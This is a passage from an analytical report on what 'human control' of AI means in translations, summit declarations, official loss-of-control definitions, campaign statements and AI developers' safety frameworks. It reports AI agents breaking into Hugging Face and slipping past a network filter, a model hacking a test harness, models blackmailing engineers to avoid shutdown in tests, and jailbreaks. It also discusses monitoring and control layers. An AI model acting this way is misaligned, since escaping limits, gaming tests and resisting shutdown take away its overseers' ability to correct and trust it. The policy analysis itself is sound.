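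The Swedish title uses *kontroll*, a word that in Swedish, Norwegian and German also means a check or an inspection, as in passport control. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a Swiss agency report on cash.ch, uses both meanings within a few paragraphs. In it, people must keep *Kontrolle* over AI, and the new institution would carry out *Kontrollen*, where the English text has "enable verification". The report also describes the institution's standards as binding, although the leaders wrote only "set standards".

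The English word "control" once meant checking too. It comes through French from a medieval term for a duplicate register, which clerks used to check accounts. If control means checking, the call is coherent, since the leaders demand checks and then list some. In modern English, it reads as a demand for power over machines followed by a list of inspections, which may be why people who want such power find the call weak while people who want inspections find it sensible.

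Translation has also changed the other two words and who does the controlling. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), which relied on Norwegian media, uses "guidance, supervision, and control". Guidance is weaker than direction, because ignoring guidance is not disobedience. Digi.no describes the aim as "international control" over AI, which puts governments in control, while the English text refers to humans.

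### Four summits

Governments had discussed AI safety at four summits before the leaders' call, and control became less prominent in the main texts over time.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI. They saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse and in "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Control here is a matter of goal-setting, since the worry is that a system will pursue something other than what people meant. EU legislators later copied the phrase almost word for word into a recital of the AI Act. The signatories also listed "appropriate human oversight" among about ten matters that need attention, without saying what would make it appropriate. They did not promise to keep AI under human control, but they asked developers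 to be open about how they measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

The leaders' declaration from Seoul in May 2024 concentrates on safety, innovation and inclusion, and calls for "human-centric" AI. A ministerial statement issued the next day is more specific. In it, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a system's capability or propensity to "evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating or adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". These examples cover much of what happened to OpenAI two years later. The ministers assumed that a person should approve replication and adaptation, but they only recognised the risk and did not require anyone to give or refuse that approval.

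The main statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, on inclusive and sustainable AI, calls for AI that is human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, but it does not call for human control. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. Some of the governments in Paris also endorsed a separate declaration on AI in weapons, which has "maintaining human control" in its title.

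The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 groups its aims under seven headings, which include access to AI resources, skills, science, and secure and trusted AI, but not human control. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China.

Many of the same governments backed the International AI Safety Report, which discusses loss of control at length, so the change in wording doesn't show that they had stopped worrying. The summits' focus had also moved from safety to investment and then to development, and contentious wording became harder to keep as more governments had to agree. "Human-centric" is particularly easy to agree on because it can describe a system that people can't control. A hospital could call its AI purchasing agent human-centric because it keeps patients supplied with gloves, even if no human could stop it.

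### Washington and Beijing

The most precise official statement on human control came from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Unlike the leaders' call, the presidents' agreement specifies what must stay under human control, which is the decision to launch a weapon. It also implies what the controller can do and when, since a person has to decide before any launch. In effect, it requires the strictest form of oversight of individual actions, with a person in the loop and no exceptions. The presidents could agree on it fairly easily because neither would want a machine to take that decision away from him.

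But the statement doesn't cover the information a leader would use to decide. If software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision himself, much as the Patriot crew did in 2003. The US government had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This covers the warning as well as the launch, although officials still have to decide which actions are critical. The two presidents could have adopted that wording, but it would have affected secret early-warning systems that neither country would let the other inspect.

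Two agreements in September 2026 concern AI in general and are much looser. In the week of the leaders' call, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

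In accounting, "internal controls" are the procedures a company's board and managers use to make reasonably sure that the company keeps honest books, obeys the law and meets its objectives. Støre's phrase "internal control" has a similar background, because Norwegian law requires employers to have a system of *internkontroll* for health and safety. Internal controls help people control a company, and they extend to its AI only as far as the company controls it. They could still matter, because good internal controls are supposed to bring important facts to the people in charge, and OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board when they resumed testing in July. But a company could pass an audit of its procedures while running a model that nobody could correct.

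Trump and Xi had also agreed on 25 September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American side called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It can keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it only becomes useful after control has failed.

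### How officials define losing control

Officials have been more willing to define loss of control than control itself. The table compares three definitions. The first comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face breach by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The second comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The third paraphrases the International AI Safety Report 2026.

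| Source | What goes wrong | Senses the definition includes | Senses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Goal-setting, shutdown ability, perhaps oversight of individual actions | Correction, meaningful human control |
| EU code of practice | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Goal-setting, correction, shutdown ability | Oversight of individual actions, meaningful human control |
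| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | None by name | None by name |

The UN panel and the EU code both define control as including the ability to "direct" and stop a system, but one adds the ability to constrain it and the other the ability to modify it. Constraining a system means limiting what it can do, usually in advance, for example by keeping it off the internet, though blocking particular actions also counts. Modifying a model means correcting it. OpenAI failed to do either in July, so a definition would need all four verbs to cover the whole incident.

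The definitions also differ in what they cover. The EU code is about models, but the UN panel thinks the challenge for governments is moving from models to agents. The Hugging Face breach supports the panel's view, because the agents acted on one another's messages. Someone who had studied the model one copy at a time might not have foreseen the breach.

None of the three official definitions includes accountability. This is reasonable if losing control is an event and who answers for it is settled later. But under these definitions, the benefits clerk who approves every payment unread has not lost control, because he could stop the system by no longer approving payments. Nor has a society in which people gradually lose their influence while every AI system obeys its owner.

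The "or" in the panel's definition is harder to interpret than any of the verbs. If it works as it does in "she can't sing, dance or act", the definition applies only when humans can't direct, constrain or stop a system in any way. On this reading, the breach by OpenAI's agents was not a loss of control, because staff stopped them, even though they had escaped direction and constraint. The panel seems to use the term this way. In its press release, it describes a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it as three conditions that "could lead to" loss of control, and finds that all three occurred together.

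The EU code is less clear, because losing control could mean losing any one of the three abilities it lists or all of them. If one is enough, OpenAI had lost control of its model by the end of June at the latest, when agents were doing things that nobody had asked them to do. The difference matters in practice because developers who follow the code have to assess the risk of losing control.

Both definitions also use the word "reliably" without a numerical threshold. Shutting down the last version of OpenAI's models took ten days from the alarm. If that doesn't count as a reliable stop, the breach was a loss of control even on the strict reading of the panel's definition. It clearly was not one under the International AI Safety Report's definition, since people regained control. The same event can therefore be a loss of control, a near miss or neither, depending on which official document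 is used.

### Where a system's objectives come from

Official definitions of AI have also changed in a way that matters for goal-setting. Salvaggio traces the change through four definitions, starting with one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries whose wording lawmakers often borrow.

| Definition of an AI system | The system's objectives | The system's autonomy |
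|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | People design the system to operate with it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | People design the system to operate with it |
| UN panel, July 2026 | No mention | Systems vary in it |

The OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined" objectives. Strictly speaking, a system that pursued goals of its own, as some people feared, would not have counted as AI. In 2023 the OECD removed "human-defined", explaining that developers program some objectives directly, that others are implicit in the rules or the training data, and that a system may learn new ones. The UN panel then left out objectives and described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act".

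Salvaggio objects that these changes leave out the people responsible. He complains that the panel's report says chatbots developed sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, when developers strengthened it through training and executives released the result. He argues that a definition that omits people will lead governments to regulate machines and overlook companies. The tracing condition from the weapons debate addresses much the same concern by requiring that a system's conduct be traceable to someone who understood it.

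Salvaggio's point about responsibility is sound, but the old definition was factually wrong. Nobody at OpenAI defined the objective of getting a passing score by breaking into another company. People chose the training that rewarded cheating and chose to run the tests, so they are responsible for the result even though they didn't define the goal. Salvaggio goes too far when he argues that models did not learn to lie and that developers had merely prompted them with language that allowed for it. OpenAI's own reviews of its training, published after his article, are evidence against this. A better definition might refer to objectives that people set directly or bring about through training, which would describe the systems accurately and still mention the people who make them.

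### What campaigners ask for

Campaigners have mostly asked for firmer limits than governments have offered. In September 2025, a group that included former heads of state and Nobel laureates urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They warned that "meaningful human control" will become increasingly difficult in the coming years, but did not explain the phrase. A month later, another group demanded a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people's abilities) until there was broad scientific consensus that development could go ahead "safely and controllably", according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*.

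This makes scientists the judges of control, although they disagree about what the word means. Yampolskiy could refuse consent forever, because he thinks full control and safety are incompatible. A researcher who thinks being able to shut a system down is enough might consent after a series of successful drills. The lack of a definition helps the campaign gather signatures but would be a serious problem if the ban became law.

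In March 2026, The Elders, a group of former political leaders, used the milder verb "manage" in the title of their appeal, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. As with *hallinta*, governments could manage AI through taxes, schools and hospitals without controlling any particular system.

The most detailed of these texts is Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute is a campaign group and think tank that works on the dangers of advanced technology. A coalition wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026, and the institute released it in March. The first of its 33 principles is that humanity must remain in control, and the others ask for nearly every sense of control:

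- Shutdown ability: human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, and nobody may design a system that can resist shutdown.
- Goal-setting: humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, and should be able to guide it.
- Oversight of individual actions: humans should be able to override AI systems, and the most autonomous ones need independent overseers with real authority to prohibit and override.
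- Meaningful human control: this appears by name, as the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems.

The declaration's signatories want people to be able to correct their personal data, including data in training sets, but they don't ask for the ability to correct AI systems. That gap is surprising, because a hospital that can only shut down or override a flawed agent will have to keep doing so. The coalition may have thought that the word "guide" covered correction.

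The definition of meaningful human control also differs from the one in the weapons debate, which centres on a person's judgement and accountability. The declaration covers accountability in other principles, which say that companies may not use AI to avoid liability and that after a failure it should be possible to find out why it happened and who is responsible. Together, these principles come close to the tracing condition.

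Some of the principles could conflict in practice. If humans may choose whether to delegate, a hospital's board may hand all its purchasing to an agent and dismiss the buyers. The board would then have exercised control in the goal-setting sense but given up most of its practical power to override the agent. The patients would have had no say in the choice. The coalition wants "democratic support" for society-wide decisions about AI's role in work and civic life, but in a case like the hospital's, the principles don't settle whether the board's freedom to delegate or the buyers' power to override comes first.

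By November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), according to its website. They include Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The coalition's political breadth is impressive, but signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, also supported the spirit of the principles and attached its own statement. The institute wants workers to help decide when and how employers introduce AI. None of the 33 principles directly mentions this kind of control, which would give the hospital's buyers a say before the agent was introduced.

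The campaign also commissioned a poll of about 1,000 likely voters in the United States. In the results published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77% agreed that AI must stay under human control, "with people deciding what to delegate" and keeping the ability to stop systems when necessary, while 11% took the opposing view. The poll is good evidence that people dislike the idea of losing control. But the question combined deciding what to delegate with being able to stop systems, so the answers don't show which of these voters care about, or whether they would give up one to keep the other.

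Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied to the leaders' call three days after its launch. He welcomed it but wanted practical measures, including licences that require companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe before both development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also wrote that the companies had already lost control of their products. Aguirre evidently uses a looser standard for loss of control than the UN panel, which treated the same breach as a warning of what could follow.

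Licensing would at least force somebody to define control, because officials can't grant or refuse a licence without a test. The main difficulty would be the word "guarantee", because no drill can show that a system will always obey, and a test before development would have to assess a system that doesn't exist yet. If officials insisted on a literal guarantee, they couldn't license any very capable system, and some of the campaign's supporters would probably be content with that. If they accepted good evidence instead, they would have to choose a level of reliability, as regulators already do for aircraft.

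The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch rejects the leaders' approach for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the Swiss agency that people are losing control over the companies that make the technology, not over the technology itself. He expects a worldwide agreement to take years. He argues that in the meantime the EU and the United States could enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer hacking, and threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

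This would let a court punish a company for a break-in without first deciding whether anybody had lost control of an AI system. It would also give executives a strong reason to care about stopping and correcting their systems. But hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI has said that nobody directed the agents to do what they did. A prosecutor would have to show that people at the company were responsible for an attack they had not ordered, which is close to the question that Salvaggio thinks official definitions have made harder to ask. Punishment after the event also does little against a first failure too large to compensate for, which is the kind that worries Aguirre most.

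## What AI developers promise

The biggest AI developers already have the safety protocols that the leaders who signed September's call want companies to adopt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. The act leaves most of the content to them, so each company decides what control means and how much of it to promise.

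### What the companies mean by control

OpenAI lists human control among its safety principles, and explains it as helping people express what they want and supervise AI systems effectively, even systems more capable than they are. The phrase covers more in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main document on dangerous capabilities, where the company warns that AI able to improve itself could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company also wants safeguards against a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) "circumventing human control and oversight". A model could do that by avoiding shutdown, undoing a correction or hiding its actions from a reviewer.

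Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a warning level for models that can get round basic oversight and understand the setting they are running in. At that level, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". When Google introduced an earlier version of this idea in September 2025, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) treated the issue as whether people could shut a model down. Google's definition is broader, because a model that falsified its test results would also undermine human control, even if it never resisted shutdown.

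Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* opens with control by users, who set the AI's goals. Meta wants to put very capable AI in people's hands so that they can "direct it towards what they value in their own lives". But the same document lists loss of control as one of three catastrophic risks, and there, according to Chin and colleagues, Meta is concerned with its own ability to understand and oversee its systems. When it released its Muse Spark model, Meta wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its new training method "doesn't replace human oversight; it elevates it". Meta's staff write the principles that guide the model, test whether it follows them, and use automated monitoring to look for problems, so most answers reach users without a person seeing them.

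Anthropic has the most detailed account of what it wants a model to accept. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company tries to train into its Claude models. Its top priority is that Claude should be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human ways of overseeing AI during the current phase of development. This oversight includes stopping an action, correcting Claude's values and shutting a model down. Being broadly safe does not mean being obedient. Claude may object to a task and refuse to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who act as a check on it.

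Most of this control belongs to the developer. If the hospital's AI purchasing agent ran on Claude, a buyer could tell it to cancel an order, but only Anthropic could retrain the model. Anthropic states that supporting human oversight doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says. The hospital's managers would therefore have less control than the term "human control" might suggest to them.

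Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also recommends that developers of very advanced AI restrict what their own employees, including the chief executive, can do with it. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.

### What would show that control was gone

Companies usually set thresholds in these documents, and crossing one is supposed to lead to more safeguards. The table gives the threshold most closely related to human control for each of the five companies. The OpenAI and xAI entries come from their 2025 frameworks.

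| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A heavily used AI system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Anthropic reports publicly on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors the model |
| Google DeepMind | A model is stealthy and aware enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | Google reassesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable |
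| Meta | A model shows abilities such as doing AI research by itself or noticing when someone is monitoring it | Meta deploys the model only if it meets the framework's standards |
| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| xAI | A model is dishonest at least half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure | xAI does not deploy the model |

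Crossing one of these thresholds would not show that people had lost control. The thresholds describe what a model could do or tends to do, and a company that had lost control of a model would more likely find out from an incident, as OpenAI did in July. They are still useful as warnings because they can alert a company before an incident. But they don't specify how often a shutdown has to work, how long a correction may take, or how many harmful actions a reviewer has to catch.

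xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has the only number in the table that anyone could check in an afternoon, and it is a lax one. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The test also doesn't show whether people could stop or correct the model.

Google's threshold is better aimed, but it sits in a lower tier, meant for harm that is "significant but not severe". The company reserves the severe tier for models that greatly speed up or fully automate AI research, where it expects misalignment to be more dangerous. Its safeguards against misaligned behaviour apply to public releases and high-risk internal uses, but are not a condition for developing the model further. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, calls it an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability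 to outsiders.

### Promises that bind the company

A company can promise to do something itself, such as stop training a model, or it can set an aim for how its model will behave. Outsiders can often check the first kind of promise, because there is a clear answer to whether training stopped.

Anthropic used to have the best-known promise of this kind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful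 ones would lose their influence.

The current version, from July 2026, commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

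- Anthropic is clearly ahead, with evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

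Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation that worries most people, a close race in which some of the companies are careless. It does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom any company has, even one with no safety policy.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the change. If the hospital were the only one in the city to give up its AI purchasing agent, it might pay more for gloves while every other hospital's agent went on misbehaving. But the promise now never requires Anthropic to give up more than its lead over other developers, and Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky,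 the board and an independent trust must also approve the decision.

Other companies have kept similar flexibility. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of a model at its highest risk level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In an earlier framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

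### Aims for the model

In its constitution, Anthropic promises to train Claude not to undermine oversight, but it can't guarantee that Claude won't. The company writes that training is still far from perfect and that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. That possibility is its main reason for wanting people to be able to correct the model.

People most need a model to accept correction when its training has failed, but its willingness to accept correction comes from the same training. Suppose one model in 20 comes out of training with harmful values, and one in 20 comes out willing to resist correction. If the two faults are unrelated, only one model in 400 has both. If a single flaw causes both, the number could be as high as one in 20, and every model with harmful values would then also resist correction.

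Anthropic evidently hopes that a flaw in Claude's values won't also lead it to undermine human oversight. It asks Claude to put safety above its other ethical principles, even when Claude is confident that undermining oversight would be right. But the company also reports that training Claude to behave in quite a narrow way often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. If so, Claude's values and its support for oversight are probably related. Successful training in one could improve the other, but nobody should count on one working when the other fails.

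*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests with invented scenarios in which models from several developers blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were among its newest at the time. The company's summary of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, presents this as a sign that it needed better safety training, which it has since changed substantially. The scenarios were artificial, but the tests revealed a failure that developers could at least correct.

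In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter also objected that giving a model complicated values makes its refusals harder to interpret. If developers train a model simply to do as it is told, any refusal is a clear warning that something has gone wrong, whereas a refusal from a model with complicated values might be a fault or good judgement. Anthropic's defence is that unexplained rules generalise badly. Its distinction between refusing a task and undermining oversight also answers part of the objection, because deceiving the overseers would still be a clear warning, though deception is much harder to notice than refusal.

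The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it, so anyone relying on the constitution needs to know which model they are using.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over who should decide how the armed forces use AI. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic agreed to most uses but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

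Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained this in a public statement on 26 February. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. This definition treats human control as oversight of individual actions. But he did not share Article 36's view that machines should never make such decisions. He thought these weapons might prove critical to national defence, and objected only because today's AI wasn't reliable enough and the necessary safeguards didn't exist.

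The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate "without human involvement". That is the weakest phrase in this dispute, since a person who only switches a weapon on is involved. The department mainly argued that the law and the chain of command govern the use of force, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations.

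On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", which resembles the accountability part of meaningful human control. OpenAI then published excerpts that allow the department to use its technology for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

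The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires human "judgement", not "control", so the contract's condition, read literally, might never apply. OpenAI presumably meant the clause to refer to the directive's requirements, but a lawyer trying to avoid it could easily start by pointing to the difference in wording.

OpenAI also relied on practical limits. It said its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices inside weapons, that it would keep its own safety software in place, and that staff with security clearance would stay involved. These measures may matter more than the clause, because a company that runs the model on its own terms can still correct it or switch it off, whereas a contract only gives it grounds for complaint. They also leave OpenAI some of the power over military use that the department had objected to Anthropic having, although OpenAI accepted the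 department's standard of lawful use.

All three parties said that people should remain in charge of weapons. They disagreed about whether those people should be the operators, the government or the company that made the software.

### Stopping development

The pauses of 2026 show a power that none of the five senses of "human control" fully covers. A company that pauses training prevents a more capable system from being built. Nobody depends on that system yet, so the pause interrupts no service.

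After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

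OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classified a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for its hacking abilities, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with restrictions on those abilities. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

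OpenAI shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. These tests checked whether people could control the model, which the thresholds in the table do not. Shelving a release protects only the public, though, and would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

Anthropic made similar decisions. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

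These decisions delayed the companies' work and cost them money, and they are the best evidence that developers will use their power to stop. They are weaker evidence that the written promises guide what developers do. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework, which it is now rewriting, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its staff had to decide what to do mostly without the guidance the framework was supposed to provide. The companies also chose when to resume, and nobody outside them had the authority to order or extend the pauses.

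### The charge that developers have little control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, thinks the companies are promising control they don't have. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that developers grow modern AI through automated training instead of designing it, so they can't find the cause of a fault and have to patch its symptoms. In 2025, for example, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that changing the instructions did not help enough because the problem lay deeper in the model.

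MIRI's other examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model found a way into the software running the test and got the answer from there. MIRI also points out that users have been able to "jailbreak" every model so far, often within hours of its release, by using cleverly worded requests to get it to ignore its developer's limits.

These cases are good evidence that developers have limited power to set a model's goals and to correct it. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers can shut a model down, since xAI could have taken Grok offline at any time. Jailbreaks are a special case because the developer loses control to another person, the user, who gets exactly what she asked for. Many of MIRI's examples come from 2024 and 2025 models, although the 2026 incidents hardly suggest that the problem has gone away.

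The companies don't claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI. MIRI quotes two OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that nobody yet had a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. Anthropic says it tests for misbehaviour, publishes what it finds and improves the training. Meta says the danger has not arrived, because its tests found that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to act in ways that would be difficult to control. That may be true of Muse Spark, but the argument will no longer apply once a model has that autonomy.

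OpenAI has the strongest answer, which is to combine several methods. It trains models to behave well, monitors them in case they don't, and limits what they can access in case the monitoring fails. A safeguard that would be inadequate alone may be good enough as one of three layers. This works only if the layers fail separately, but OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the guarding models have had the same training as the models they guard, one flaw could defeat all three layers.

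## Whether official wording should be made precise

The 22 leaders who signed the call in September 2026 could have specified who must be able to do what, to which AI systems, and how reliably, but fewer of them would probably have signed. People in the debate over autonomous weapons have argued for years about whether more precise wording is worth losing signatures.

### The case for leaving the phrase open

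The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" but interpret it differently. State X thinks a person must approve each of a weapon's actions. State Y thinks it is enough if a person can watch and veto them. State Z thinks that programming the weapon counts as controlling it.

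Crootof considers this a normal way to make international law. States find it easier to agree on a vague principle first and work out later what it requires. They accepted a right to life, for example, although they disagreed about abortion and capital punishment.

The meaning of a vague phrase can also develop with the technology. The law of war already bans weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", which clearly rules out the worst cases and leaves room for argument about the rest. When campaigners said this rule already made anti-personnel mines illegal, the United States replied that it did not cover mines that deactivate or destroy themselves. States have to review the legality of new weapons, and Crootof expects "meaningful human control" to become more concrete as they apply it to real weapons.

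A definition may also be a bad one, and Crootof mainly fears definitions that are too strict. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Under the strict definition, a commander might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile, which could put the crew and nearby civilians at greater risk. Crootof would therefore keep the phrase vague but rule out any interpretation that weakens the existing duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

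A definition could just as easily require too little, especially if every government can veto it. Critics can always say that a weapon fails an undefined standard, but a weak definition lets the weapon's owner reply that it meets the official one.

### The case against

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Her earlier post on a blog run by the ICRC, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), describes her fighter pilot's mission in more detail. He flies through heavy rain at night to a point from which his bomb can reach the target. A computer suggests when to release it, and he presses the switch. One can argue that he makes no informed decision, or that he does, because he knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't settle which view is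 right.

Ekelhof also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces choose targets could weaken existing law. Her complaint is therefore a reason to study military practice before writing a definition.

Adding detail to a definition doesn't always help. Crootof notes that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's definition, they would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about what makes a decision "informed" or training "proper". Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* points out that the law already requires one proposed element, gathering information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects. These are good objections to definitions that replace "meaningful" with other vague adjectives, but they are weaker against a definition that contains a time limit or a pass mark.

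The worst effect of vague wording is probably nominal control. Suppose a regulator requires a hospital's AI purchasing agent to be "under human control". The cheapest way to comply is to pay one clerk to click "approve". Another hospital employs three trained buyers who have time to telephone suppliers. An inspector with only that phrase to apply will find a person, a button and a log at both hospitals, and will have to pass both. The careful hospital pays more and gets no credit for it, so its managers will eventually question the expense. If something goes wrong at the other hospital, the clerk will probably take the blame. Crootof calls a person in this position a "human rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat. Manheim and Homewood's remedy, as described earlier, is to make the organisation document what the person is there to catch.

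The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks that people should first state what the control is for. She lists five purposes, and each of them puts the person in a different place:
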